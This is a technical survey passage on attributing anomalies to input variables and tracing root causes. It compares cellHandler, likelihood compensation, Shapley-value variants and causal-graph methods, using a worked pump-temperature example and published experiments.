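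### Estimating what a value should have been

Statisticians call a wrong entry in an otherwise sound row of a data table a cellwise outlier. *Detecting Deviating Data Cells* (Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2016) describes its method as the first to find such entries using the correlations between variables. The method also estimates what each wrong entry should have been.

With many inputs there are too many sets of repairs to try. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's method, cellHandler, instead treats the repair as a regression problem. It looks for a list of changes δ that makes

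D²(x − δ) + λ Σⱼ |δⱼ|

small, where λ is a constant. The penalty is the total distance that the readings have to move, which keeps most of the changes at zero. Since this would discourage the program from moving a reading that is very far out, the method lowers the penalty for inputs more than 1.5 standard deviations from their means.

The program first changes the input for which the penalised score falls fastest, then adds the others one at a time, which ranks the inputs without trying every set. At each step it sets the inputs chosen so far to their expected values given the rest and records how much further the score falls. It flags each input whose addition lowers the score by more than 6.63.

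For Example A, cellHandler starts with the motor, which lowers the score to 0, and flags nothing else. For Example B, it again starts with the motor, which lowers the score by 3.04, and then adds the bearing, which lowers it by another 12.96. Applied literally, the rule flags only the bearing, even though its reading is exactly what the motor predicts. When Raymaekers and Rousseeuw use cellHandler to estimate covariances, they assign each input the largest drop in score at its own step or any later one, and this version flags both inputs.

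In simulations with 20 inputs, a fifth of the entries were wrong, and the wrong values were often not unusual on their own. The cellHandler method found more of the wrong entries than three competing methods. Some competitors had higher precision when the errors were large, but cellHandler had the best balance between precision and recall.

The method was also applied to 16 chemicals in the urine of 512 children aged 10 or younger. One of these was a breakdown product of acrylonitrile, which is present in tobacco smoke. Fewer than 2% of the children had unusual levels of it when it was judged alone, but 11% did when it was judged against the level predicted from the other chemicals. By this second measure, the proportion with raised levels rose from 4.7% in households with only non-smoking adults to 72.7% in homes where two adults smoked indoors. The levels judged alone showed no such pattern.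 This is better evidence than a simulation because the smoking data came from a separate questionnaire.

A method can also penalize the number of inputs changed instead of how far they move. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022) do this in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*. Their method estimates the covariances and flags wrong entries at the same time, using the likelihood of the unflagged entries.

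### Likelihood compensation

Some detectors monitor an outcome instead of the inputs' joint density. A model f forecasts y, such as a building's energy use, from inputs x, and the anomaly score is −ln p(y | x). This score is the outcome's chain-rule term when the outcome comes last in the ordering. Idé and colleagues developed likelihood compensation for such detectors. The reviewer must be able to query f but doesn't need its formula or training data.

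The method assumes that the forecast errors are Gaussian with variance σ². It looks for the correction δ to the inputs that minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σⱼ δⱼ² + ν Σⱼ |δⱼ|

The first term falls as the corrected forecast approaches the actual outcome. The last term sets small corrections to zero. On its own, it tends to pick one of several correlated inputs at random, so Idé and colleagues add the squared term. The program proceeds as follows:

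1. Estimate σ² from other cases, giving more weight to those with similar inputs.
2. Start with a correction close to zero.
3. Estimate how strongly the forecast responds to each input by making small random changes to the input and averaging the slopes. This works even if the forecast has jumps.
4. Multiply each slope by the remaining gap between outcome and forecast, divide by σ², and move the correction a small step in that direction, shrinking it slightly.
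5. Set any part of the correction below a threshold to zero, and reduce the other parts by the threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the correction settles.

Suppose a model forecasts the pump's power use, in standardized units, as twice the motor temperature plus the bearing temperature. Both temperatures are 1, so the forecast is 3, but the actual value is 6. With σ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ν = 0, the corrections are +1.09 for the motor and +0.55 for the bearing. If the actual value is 0, they are −1.09 and −0.55. The deviation determines the size and sign of the corrections, but for a linear model, the ranking of the inputs by correction size depends only on their coefficients, so the motor comes first for every anomaly. The penalty also ignores how the inputs are correlated, although a user could replace it with one that rules out unrealistic combinations.

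In one experiment, Idé and colleagues use a forecast surface shaped like a Mexican hat. At the test point the forecast is about 0.1, and the actual outcome is either 0.2 or 0. Likelihood compensation moves the input towards the peak for the higher outcome and away from it for the lower one. The comparison methods don't distinguish between the two cases. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the forecast near the test point and reports the slopes, and it gives −0.29 for both.

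*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* adds tests on real data. In one set of California housing data, the most anomalous district had an unusually low median income and unusually large households. Likelihood compensation's correction raised the income and left household size almost unchanged, because household size has little to do with house prices. The paper also compared the inputs that each method ranked in its top quarter, using the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets. LIME agreed with likelihood compensation on 80% to 100% of these inputs, Shapley values on 67% to 80%, and a ranking by each input's separate deviation on 20% to 30%. On the California data, LIME ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the signs were compatible for only 48% of inputs. The linear example suggests this pattern. None of these datasets has a known correct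 answer, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

The building case comes closer to a real test. The researchers had a month of hourly data from an office building in India, with 12 inputs for the weather and the time. The score was exceptionally high on October 2 and around October 19. Likelihood compensation, run on 24 hours at a time, highlighted the time of day and the Saturday and Sunday indicators around October 19, a Thursday. The building had used power as it would on a weekend. Both dates were national holidays, which the model's calendar did not include. The researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine, and the building professionals they worked with valued the finding.

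### Methods that ignore the deviation

One argument for likelihood compensation is that its rivals are deviation-agnostic. *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) defines a method as deviation-agnostic if its attributions stay the same when the actual outcome changes and the inputs don't. The paper proves that LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values have this flaw, even when applied to the deviation f(x) − y instead of the forecast.

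For a given case, y is a constant, so subtracting it from f changes none of the slopes and integrated gradients stay the same. In a Shapley value, the constant appears in both v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S) and cancels. In LIME, the intercept of the fitted line absorbs it. For the pump's power forecast, the mean-fill Shapley shares are 2 for the motor and 1 for the bearing, whether the pump actually used 6 or 0.

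The proofs need f(x) − y to be the function that the method explains. If the value function is the squared error, the constant no longer cancels, because squaring multiplies it by the forecast. The mean-fill shares then depend on the outcome:

| Actual outcome | Squared error with no inputs known | With both known | Motor's share | Bearing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 9 | −18 | −9 |
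| 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Other researchers had already applied Shapley values to errors of this kind. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), researchers deliberately introduced a room-labelling error into a model that predicts how long medical procedures take. A plot of the model's total error over time didn't reveal it, but the room's share of the error changed from negative to positive when the mislabelling began. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that explaining a mortality model's error gives different insights from explaining its output. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) divides each observation's error in the same way, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the general form of this value function. The criticism therefore doesn't extend to Shapley values of an anomaly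 score.

Still, these shares measure something different from likelihood compensation. When the outcome is 6, both shares are negative because the temperatures moved the forecast from 0 to 3, closer to the truth. The shares account for the drop in error from 36 to 9, while the reviewer wants to know why the error is still 9. In this linear example, the motor's share is twice the bearing's for either outcome, so dividing the score makes the shares depend on the deviation but doesn't change the order of the inputs.

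The criticism doesn't apply to a detector that scores the inputs' joint density, like the pump's D², because there is no separate outcome to ignore.

### A lower score and the cause of the anomaly

Likelihood compensation takes the outcome as given and corrects only the inputs. If the pump's power meter was wrong, the method would still suggest changing the temperatures. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* acknowledges that the problem becomes ill-posed when the error in the outcome is larger than the model allows. The cause may also be missing from the inputs. In the building case, the method suggested changing Thursday to a weekend day, which was a useful clue, but someone had to recognise that the date was a holiday.

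Reporting only the best repair also leaves out how good the other repairs are. Idé and Abe's method estimates a probability distribution for each input's correction, which at least shows the reviewer how uncertain that correction is. But separate distributions for the motor and the bearing can't show that exactly one of them needs a repair in Example A.

Flexible models add another risk. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* points out that likelihood compensation mirrors adversarial training, since it looks for input changes that make a model's error small, while adversarial training looks for small changes that make the error as large as possible. If a model has quirks that let a tiny change spoil a good forecast, they may also let a tiny change correct a bad one, even though that change means nothing for the building or the pump.

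Even with a perfect model, changing a reading differs from changing the machine. Suppose that in Example B the motor overheated and warmed the bearing. The smallest change to the readings that makes the score normal alters both, which suggests two faults. The best change to the motor reading alone sets it to 3.24, the value expected beside a hot bearing, and leaves a score of 12.96. But fixing the motor would also cool the bearing, so one repair would return the score to normal. Predicting that requires a counterfactual from a causal model in which the bearing's temperature follows the motor's.

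## Tracing an anomaly to its cause

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, and structural equations add how they do it. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes, called its parents, plus a noise term that stands for everything else. If the motor warms the bearing, the pump's standardized temperatures follow

motor = N₁

bearing = 0.9 × motor + N₂

where N₁ has variance 1 and N₂ has variance 0.19. The noise terms are 2 and −1.8 in Example A, and 4 and 0 in Example B. Divided by their standard deviations, they are the numbers that a Cholesky factorisation gives when causes come before effects. A root cause is a variable whose own equation or noise term behaved abnormally. In Example B that is only the motor, because the bearing followed its equation exactly.

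If the bearing warmed the motor instead, the two equations would swap roles. Both models give the same variances and correlation, so they assign the same density to every pair of readings if the data are Gaussian. Data from normal operation therefore can't show which model is true, however much the engineer collects. But the second model gives Example A noise terms of 0 for the bearing and 2 for the motor, which attributes the whole anomaly to the motor. To find out which way the heat flows, the engineer would have to warm one part and measure the other's temperature.

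### Two explanations of Example A

Even if the engineer knows that the motor warms the bearing, the right attribution in Example A depends on what went wrong. If the motor sensor wrongly jumped to 2, it accounts for the whole score of 21.05. If the motor really was at 2 and the bearing failed to warm with it, the motor accounts for 4 and the bearing for 17.05. The covariances are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish a sensor fault from a bearing fault.

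*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) builds this difference into the causal model by giving every variable a true value and a reading. A mechanistic anomaly (a spreading fault) changes the true value and therefore the variables that depend on it, while a measurement anomaly (an isolated fault) changes only the reading. For each combination of faults, the model computes how probable the readings are, averaging over the true values that faulty sensors hide, and multiplies this probability by how common those faults are.

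Applied to Example A, with faulty values equally likely anywhere in a wide range, the calculation gives these relative likelihoods:

| Fault | What normal behaviour has to explain | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Motor sensor reads wrongly | Bearing at 0 | 2,200 |
| Bearing, or its sensor, is wrong | Motor at 2 | 300 |
| Motor overheated to 2 | Bearing at 0 beside a motor at 2 | 1 |

An overheated motor is nearly ruled out because the bearing would have warmed up too. If motor sensor faults and bearing faults are equally common, the sensor is about 7.4 times as likely to be at fault as the bearing. On a pump whose bearings fail ten times as often as its motor sensors, the bearing is more likely to be at fault.

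A third thermometer can help show whether the fault is at the bearing or in the motor sensor. Suppose the motor also warms the oil, with the same correlation of 0.9. If the oil thermometer reads 1.8, the motor probably is hot, and the odds shift to 20 to 1 in favour of a fault at the bearing. If it reads 0, the odds are about 28,000 to 1 in favour of a fault in the motor sensor. Neither reading distinguishes a cold bearing from a stuck bearing sensor, because the bearing affects no other variable in this graph. Suhr and colleagues show that these two kinds of fault can't be told apart for any variable without effects when erroneous readings and anomalous true values follow the same distribution. More data on the same variables doesn't help, but a thermometer on something the bearing heats would.

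Each variable can be normal or have a faulty mechanism, a faulty sensor or both, so 15 variables allow more than a billion combinations. CALI, a method by Suhr and colleagues, starts by assuming no faults and adds them as long as each one improves the likelihood by more than a penalty for extra faults. With three variables, it came close to the results of an exhaustive search in 48 seconds instead of 1,191.

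The researchers also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One trip of 3.9 miles had a recorded time of 95 minutes and a fare of $10, and CALI classed the time as a measurement error. Two short trips cost $52 each, which it classed as a change in mechanism. That was correct, because $52 is the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport. But these were among the cases with the highest confidence, so they don't show how often CALI is right.

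A more systematic test used a physical apparatus with a known causal graph. Given that graph, CALI found 90% of the medium-strength root causes. Only one competitor reached that rate, and only for strong faults. CALI did worse when it had to learn the graph from data, because the learned graphs differed substantially from the true one even when the data contained no anomalies. For strong faults, a neural network with Shapley values and no causal graph did as well as CALI with the true graph. Suhr and colleagues suggest that the apparatus favoured such methods because its causal chains have at most two steps.

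Their model also assumes that nothing in the system responds to the readings. If a controller starts a fan whenever the motor sensor reads hot, a false high reading cools the bearing, so the fault spreads beyond the sensor.

### Noise terms as players

When the graph and the equations are both known, Shapley values can divide a score among the noise terms instead of the readings. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, start with one target variable that a detector has flagged and score it as −ln of its tail probability. To find what a noise term contributed, they redraw that term at random from its usual distribution, hold the others fixed, and recompute the probability that the target would be at least as extreme as it was.

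In Example B, with the bearing at 3.6 as the target, the results are:

| Noise terms redrawn | Chance of a bearing reading this extreme | −ln of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Motor's | 0.000063 | 9.67 |
| Bearing's | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.00032 | 8.05 |

Redrawing the motor's term adds 9.67 if done first and 7.36 if done second, so the motor's share is the average, 8.51. The bearing's share is −0.46. This attributes nearly all of the anomaly to the motor, which is right if the motor overheated and warmed the bearing.

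Using noise terms as players also avoids the dispute over how to fill in missing inputs. Because the noise terms are independent, their marginal and conditional distributions are the same, and no draw produces a pair of temperatures that violates the equations.

In Example A, the method doesn't show that the two temperatures have stopped agreeing, because it explains why one variable is extreme. The bearing reads exactly its average, so its score as a target is 0 and both shares are 0. If the target is the motor, its score is 3.09 and the motor gets all of it. An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019), scores each variable given the values of its parents, which tests whether the variable's equation still holds. In Example A this gives 3.09 for the motor and 10.2 for the bearing. It detects the broken relationship, but it gives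 the bearing the higher score even when the motor sensor is at fault. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind, that the total anomaly of a case splits into a sum with one term for each causal mechanism.

Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate their shares with an event that happens only when several independent conditions hold at once. Each condition's share is −ln of its probability, so probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/100 give shares of 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. A condition that holds half the time can therefore explain little of a rare event.

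They tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations, where one to five noise terms were 3 to 5 standard deviations from their means. It ranked the root causes better than z-scores, which measure each variable's distance from its mean in standard deviations. It still did no worse than the z-scores after they removed 40% of the arrows at random. They warn against generalising from this result, because equations of the wrong form could cause larger errors than missing arrows.

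Their real example is a river station in England, New Jumbles Rock, just below the point where three rivers meet. The model sets the flow there equal to the sum of the flows at three upstream stations, plus a noise term for any other water. They estimated the normal distributions from nine years of daily measurements. On four days in March 2019, the flow was more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the method attributed these peaks mainly to the upstream stations. This is sensible, but the equation nearly guarantees it, because a peak in the sum has to come from the upstream flows unless the extra water was also unusual. The researchers fixed the equation from knowledge of rivers because weather affects all the stations at once, which would have biased a regression. Rain probably caused the floods, but it isn't one of the measured variables, so the method can't attribute any of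 the anomaly to it.

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise terms but replaces the Shapley average. Its method, SIREN, trains neural networks to estimate the slope of the log-density. It then moves the noise terms from the anomalous case towards normal values along many random paths and adds up each term's effect along the way. SIREN allows nonlinear equations and needs no training data when it explains an anomaly, but it still requires the causal graph.

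SIREN deliberately drops the symmetry axiom, because a cause and its effect play different roles. Nguyen and colleagues replace it with an axiom that gives each term the change in score when it is added to the terms before it in causal order, as the chain rule does. Their proof doesn't establish that SIREN satisfies this axiom, and their proof that the attributions add up to the score is also faulty. The definition multiplies each term's effect by half the distance from its reference value to its observed value. This factor differs between terms, but the proof treats it as a constant. For a single standard Gaussian noise term with value 4 and reference value 0, the score rises by 8 but the attribution is 16. SIREN's attributions are therefore better read as a ranking than as a division of the score.

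They do well as rankings. Nguyen and colleagues grade rankings on a scale where 100 is perfect. On random graphs of 50 to 100 variables with nonlinear equations, SIREN averaged 85, the method of Budhathoki and colleagues 59, and separate z-scores 42. A much simpler method, which ranks variables by how far they lie from the values predicted from their parents, averaged 73 and picked the first root cause about as well as SIREN. On a simulated online shop with linear delays, SIREN and the Shapley method tied at 92.

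### When the largest anomaly is the cause

Reliable causal graphs are rare, and even with a correct graph, the equations still have to be estimated. A regression fitted to normal data has to predict the bearing's temperature when the motor is at 4, where there is almost no data. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) avoids the regressions by using only each variable's own anomaly score, and examines when it is safe to blame the variable with the highest score.

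The argument rests on a result that Budhathoki and colleagues prove for tail-probability scores. Among cases in which one variable scores at least c, the chance that another scores at least c + δ is at most e^(−δ). For example, if the motor scores 5 or more, the bearing has at most a 5% chance of scoring 8 or more. A weak anomaly is therefore unlikely to cause a much stronger one, provided that nothing else affects both variables. Orchard and colleagues extend this to longer causal chains. They assume one root cause and a polytree, which is a graph with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Their second method, for known graphs, searches along the arrows and needs no cut-off for what counts as anomalous.

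*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses the same principle to test proposed graphs. The test adds up the amounts by which variables score higher than their supposed causes, and a large total is evidence against the graph. It also assumes a polytree.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition*, work out exactly when the highest squared z-score belongs to the root cause. They assume linear equations and a fault that shifts one variable and spreads to its effects. Suppose the shift is δ, the root cause has standard deviation σᵣ, and each unit of change in it moves variable k by α. The root cause moves by δ/σᵣ standard deviations and variable k by αδ/σₖ. For a large enough fault, the root cause therefore stands out more than k if

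σₖ² > α²σᵣ²

and less if the inequality is reversed. The condition always holds in a polytree, and whenever no arrow has a negative effect. It holds for the pump, where a motor fault of 4 moves the bearing by only 3.6.

It can fail when a third variable affects both and its effects partly cancel. Suppose a heavier load warms the motor but also speeds up a fan that cools the bearing:

motor = load + N₁

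bearing = motor − load + N₂

Let the load and N₁ have variance 1, and N₂ have variance 0.25. Normally the fan removes the heat that the load produces, so the bearing's temperature varies less than the motor's, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.41. If a fault adds 5 to the motor's temperature, the fan doesn't respond, because the load hasn't changed. The bearing's temperature also rises by 5, which is 4.5 standard deviations for the bearing but only 3.5 for the motor. Blaming the part with the largest anomaly would then usually pick the bearing instead of the motor, and this mistake becomes more likely as the fault grows.

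*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) also criticises the assumption that the root cause has the highest score. It gives each component of a system an internal score and an external score. It proves that combining the two can rank the root cause first even if the fault's effects grow as they spread, as long as the other components' internal scores stay low.

### Searching for the right order

It may still be possible to find the root cause without the graph, even though z-scores fail. If the inputs are in causal order and one of them has a large fault, the chain rule's residuals (the numbers z from the Cholesky factorisation) are close to zero except for the faulty input's. In the fan example, the fault of 5 gives residuals of 0, 5 and 0 when the order is load, motor, bearing, but 4.5, 0 and 2.2 when the order is bearing, load, motor.

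Li and colleagues prove that this pattern identifies the root cause. For the average effect of a fault, at least one order leaves a single nonzero residual, and in every such order that residual belongs to the root cause. The order only has to place the root cause after its parents and before the variables it affects, so it need not be the true causal order. Finding the root cause is therefore easier than finding the causal graph, which normal data often can't determine.

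The result also applies to isolated faults, although the paper models only faults that spread to other variables. A false reading that affects nothing else behaves like a fault in a variable that has no effect on the others, so placing the faulty input last leaves a single residual.

In practice, every residual contains some ordinary variation, so the program takes the largest residual in each order, subtracts the second largest, and divides the difference by the second largest. An input's root-cause score is the highest such value among the orders in which its residual is the largest. To avoid trying every order, the program uses z-scores to estimate which inputs the fault has affected, puts the others first, and tries each affected input immediately after them. With 100 inputs and ten random shuffles per attempt, this takes at most 50,500 orders instead of about 10¹⁵⁸.

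In Example A, putting the motor first gives residuals of 2 for the motor and −4.13 for the bearing, and the bearing scores 1.06. Putting the bearing first gives residuals of 0 for the bearing and 4.59 for the motor, and the motor's score is infinite. The method therefore attributes the anomaly to the motor, which is wrong if the motor really was at 2 and the bearing failed to follow. The guarantee applies only as the fault becomes much larger than ordinary variation, and a motor reading of 2 is well within ordinary variation. If the bearing had fallen 18 below the value expected with the motor at 2, the bearing would score 19.6 and the motor 1.3.

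The researchers developed the method to find the genes behind rare inherited diseases. Their data gave the activity of 19,736 genes in skin cells from 423 people with a suspected single-gene disorder. For 58 patients, earlier work had already identified the likely mutation. Because there were far more genes than people, the covariance matrix was too hard to estimate, so the program analysed each gene together with a small set of related genes. This version has no theoretical guarantee.

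The method ranked the right gene first in 28 of the 58 patients, in the top 10 in 46 and in the top 20 in 51. It did better than squared z-scores for 30 patients, worse for 10 and equally well for 18. For two patients it ranked the right gene first, while z-scores ranked it 3,057th and 1,657th. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose to combine two sets of samples after seeing that this worked better on the same 58 patients. Still, reducing nearly 20,000 candidates to 20 for most patients is useful, and the mutations provide a ground truth that most tests of attribution lack.

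### The precision matrix as a shortcut

Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, replace the search with one matrix multiplication. They multiply the precision matrix by the case's deviations from the mean, which gives the numbers gₖ from the formula for repairs. For linear equations with uncorrelated noise terms, these have a causal meaning:

gₖ = Nₖ/σₖ² − Σ (effect of k on c) × N_c/σ_c², summed over the variables c that k directly affects

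Here σₖ² is the variance of the noise term Nₖ. If only the root cause has an abnormal noise term, that term appears only in the g of the root cause and of its parents. The other variables affected by the fault look normal by this measure because they still follow their equations.

In Example B, g is 4 for the motor and 0 for the bearing. If the bearing's temperature rises by 4 beside an average motor, g is −18.9 for the motor and 21.05 for the bearing. The motor is on the list of suspects because it is a parent of the faulty bearing, but its reading is 0 and the fault hasn't reached it. Schkoda and Janzing prove that if the graph has no cycles, only the root cause has both an abnormal reading and an abnormal g. If the graph has cycles, a parent that the root cause also affects stays on the list.

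Their score for each input is gₖ²/ωₖₖ, set to zero if the input's own squared z-score is below a threshold. Without the threshold, this is Alcala and Qin's reconstruction-based contribution. The new paper adds an explanation of why a healthy parent of the faulty input can have a large contribution, and a way to exclude that parent.

In simulations with 50 variables and no cycles, the method was as accurate as the search over orders, and with 100 variables or with cycles it was more accurate. With 100 variables it took 1.6 seconds, while the search took more than three hours. Li and colleagues report that the search took about 17 seconds in their own runs with 100 variables, so its speed depends heavily on the settings. On the gene data, both methods clearly beat ranking by separate anomaly scores. On most of the other real datasets, which came mainly from online services, all the methods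 did about equally well.

### Why the mean fill finds a single large fault

The mean-fill Shapley share that Mayrhofer and Filzmoser derived is dₖ × gₖ, the input's deviation from its mean times its entry in the same list. It therefore combines the two conditions of Schkoda and Janzing without needing a threshold. Suppose one input r has a fault of size δ that spreads through a graph without cycles, and everything else is at its average:

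- The deviation dₖ is nonzero only for r and the variables it affects.
- The number gₖ is nonzero only for r and its parents.
- Without cycles, no parent of r is also affected by r, so the product is nonzero only for r.

The share of r is δ × δ/σᵣ², which is the whole score. The mean fill also assigns the whole score to an isolated fault, so it finds a single fault in an otherwise average case, whether or not the fault spreads, without needing the graph.

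It also works in the fan example, where the bearing had the highest z-score. The deviations are 0 for the load, 5 for the motor and 5 for the bearing, and the corresponding values of g are −5, 5 and 0. The shares are 0, 25 and 0, so the motor is assigned the whole score.

Real cases also contain ordinary variation. If the load in the fan example is 1 above average, the shares become −4 for the load, 30 for the motor and 0 for the bearing. The root cause's share grows with the square of the fault, while the shares of the other inputs grow only in proportion to it, so the errors matter less as the fault gets larger. Example A shows what happens with a small fault. Suppose the motor really is at 2 and the bearing falls short of its expected 1.8 by various amounts:

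| Shortfall of the bearing | Bearing reading | Motor's share | Bearing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Example A) | 0 | 21.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 51.4 | 84.2 |
| 10 | −8.2 | 98.7 | 431.6 |

The bearing gets the larger share only when its shortfall exceeds 3.8, almost nine times the standard deviation of 0.44 around its expected value. A fault can therefore be easy to detect but too small to locate. Detecting it requires the shortfall to be large relative to 0.44, but locating it also requires the shortfall to be large relative to the motor's own deviation of 2.

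The guarantee also holds only if the fault spreads according to the equations for normal operation. If the motor reads 4 and warms the bearing only half as much as usual, to 1.8, the shares are 50.1 for the motor and −17.1 for the bearing. The motor still ranks first, but its share is larger than the total score of 33.

An anomaly can also be attributed to more than one input when its cause is unmeasured. Schkoda and Janzing treat the first measured variables that such a cause reaches as the root causes, because no method can identify a variable that isn't in the data. If a hot pump room raises both parts to 3.8, the mean fill gives each of them 7.6, but replacing either part would not cool the room.

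## How much blame falls on the wrong input

The next table lists each method's results for the two pumps, with the motor's share first. The correlation is 0.9, and D² is 21.05 for Example A and 16 for Example B.

| Method | Example A (2, 0) | Example B (4, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | (4, 0) | (16, 12.96) |
| Chain rule, motor first | (4, 17.05) | (16, 0) |
| Chain rule, bearing first | (21.05, 0) | (3.04, 12.96) |
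| Subset-density Shapley | (12.53, 8.53) | (9.52, 6.48) |
| Mean-fill Shapley | (21.05, 0) | (16, 0) |
| Shapley, marginal fill | (20.05, −1) | (15, −1) |
| Shapley, conditional fill | (11.53, 7.53) | (8.52, 5.48) |
| Shapley, search for a low score (shortcut, no penalty) | (14.66, 6.39) | (11.14, 4.86) |
| Fall in score when one input is repaired | (21.05, 17.05) | (3.04, 0) |
| Noise terms redrawn, bearing as target (another scale) | (0, 0) | (8.51, −0.46) |
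| Smallest set of repairs | motor | both |
| Search over orders for a single large residual | motor | motor |

If the motor warms the bearing, a causal graph gives the same answer as the chain rule with the motor first. This is the only row that attributes most of Example A's score to the bearing. If the bearing sensor was stuck at 0 while the motor really was at 2, every other method either points to the healthy motor or detects no anomaly.

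### One fault and two inputs

Two examples can't show how the errors depend on the correlation, but a short calculation can. Take two standardized inputs with correlation r, and let input 1 have a fault of size f while nothing else is unusual. An isolated fault gives the readings (f, 0). A spreading fault gives (f, rf), because input 2 follows input 1 as it normally does. The scores are

isolated fault: D² = f² / (1 − r²)

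spreading fault: D² = f²

For an isolated fault, putting the faulty input first in the chain rule gives it f² and gives the other input r²f² / (1 − r²), which is a fraction r² of the score. Putting the faulty input last gives the other input nothing, since its own reading is average. For a spreading fault, the other input gets nothing if it comes second and r²f², again a fraction r² of the score, if it comes first. The better order therefore depends on the kind of fault, which the reviewer seldom knows.

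Subset-density Shapley averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, so its false blame is r²/2 for both kinds of fault. Mean-fill Shapley gives zero false blame, because the non-faulty input is at its mean in one kind of fault and at the value predicted from the faulty input in the other.

| Method | Isolated fault | Spreading fault | Value of the nonzero formula at r = 0.5 | at 0.9 | at 0.99 |
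|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, faulty input first | r² | 0 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Chain rule, faulty input last | 0 | r² | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Subset-density Shapley | r²/2 | r²/2 | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49% |
| Mean-fill Shapley | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Each input alone (share of the summed scores) | 0 | r² / (1 + r²) | 20% | 45% | 49% |

In the sensor-attack simulations, the healthy sensor received this same fraction, r²/2, of the score. The blame it received grew because the score grows with the square of the attack's size.

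The effect of repairs has to be measured differently, because the falls in score from repairing each input don't add up to the total score. Repairing the faulty input alone removes the whole score of an isolated fault, but only 1 − r² of the score of a spreading fault. That is 75% at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. If an overheated motor warms a bearing and their temperatures have a correlation of 0.99, correcting only the motor reading lowers the score by about 2%, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the motor was irrelevant.

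These formulas assume one fault, no ordinary variation and a Gaussian model whose means and covariances are known exactly. The mean fill depends most on these assumptions. It gives the innocent input a share of zero only on average, and ordinary variation moves that share above and below zero. The standard deviation of the share is about r/f of the score for an isolated fault and about r / (f√(1 − r²)) for a spreading fault. With a fault of 5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, these are 18% and 41%. At a correlation of 0.99, the figure for a spreading fault is 140%, so the innocent input's share can easily be larger than the whole score, whether positive or negative.

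With two inputs, subset-density Shapley, single-input repair and the mean fill all rank the inputs in the order of their separate scores. The mean fill does so because its two shares differ by (x₁² − x₂²) / (1 − r²). The methods assign different amounts of blame but always agree on which input to blame more. For a fault of 5 standard deviations, they rank the faulty input first in more than 99% of cases if the fault is isolated, at correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If it spreads, they do so in 99% of cases at 0.5, 87% at 0.9 and 64% at 0.99, the last not much better than chance. With three or more inputs, the rankings can differ.

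### Small errors in the covariances

In practice the correlation r is an estimate, and every conditional term divides by 1 − r². The factor 1/(1 − r²) is 1.3 at r = 0.5, 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99.

Suppose two thermometers on one motor have a correlation of 0.99 and read 2 and 1.6. The chain rule gives the first thermometer 4 and the second 7.3, so the second looks more suspicious. If the engineer estimates the correlation as 0.98, the second thermometer's term falls to 3.3 and the first looks more suspicious. The same error of 0.01 has a much smaller effect when the true correlation is 0.9. For readings of 2 and 0.6, it lowers the second term from 7.6 to 6.7.

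Judging by the size of the factor alone overstates the danger from small samples. For clean Gaussian data, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, so it shrinks as fast as the factor grows. With 100 training cases, the standard error is 0.019 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.99.

Contaminated data are worse, because their errors don't shrink in this way. Suppose a data set has 100 clean cases and one bad case, in which the first thermometer reads its average and the second reads 3 standard deviations too high. The bad case lowers the estimated correlation from 0.99 to 0.95 and the factor from 50 to about 10. If the true correlation is 0.9, it lowers the estimate to 0.86 and the factor from 5.3 to 3.9. One false reading in the training data can therefore hide most of the evidence that two closely linked sensors disagree.

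A common remedy for unstable estimates is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of it when estimating Shapley values for correlated inputs. The paper reports steadier rankings and values close to those of Kernel SHAP, a popular program that fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. But agreement with a method that ignores correlation is weak evidence of accuracy when the inputs are correlated. Shrinkage also has a drawback for the thermometers, since lowering their correlation from 0.99 to 0.97 cuts the second one's term from 7.3 to 2.0.

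### How far conditional Shapley estimates miss

For a Gaussian density, filling in missing inputs conditionally on the known ones requires only the covariances. For other models, a program has to learn how the missing inputs vary given the known ones, which gets harder as the correlation rises. In a three-input example, Chen and colleagues found that conditional estimates converged more slowly at higher correlations, while independent inputs gave the exact answer immediately.

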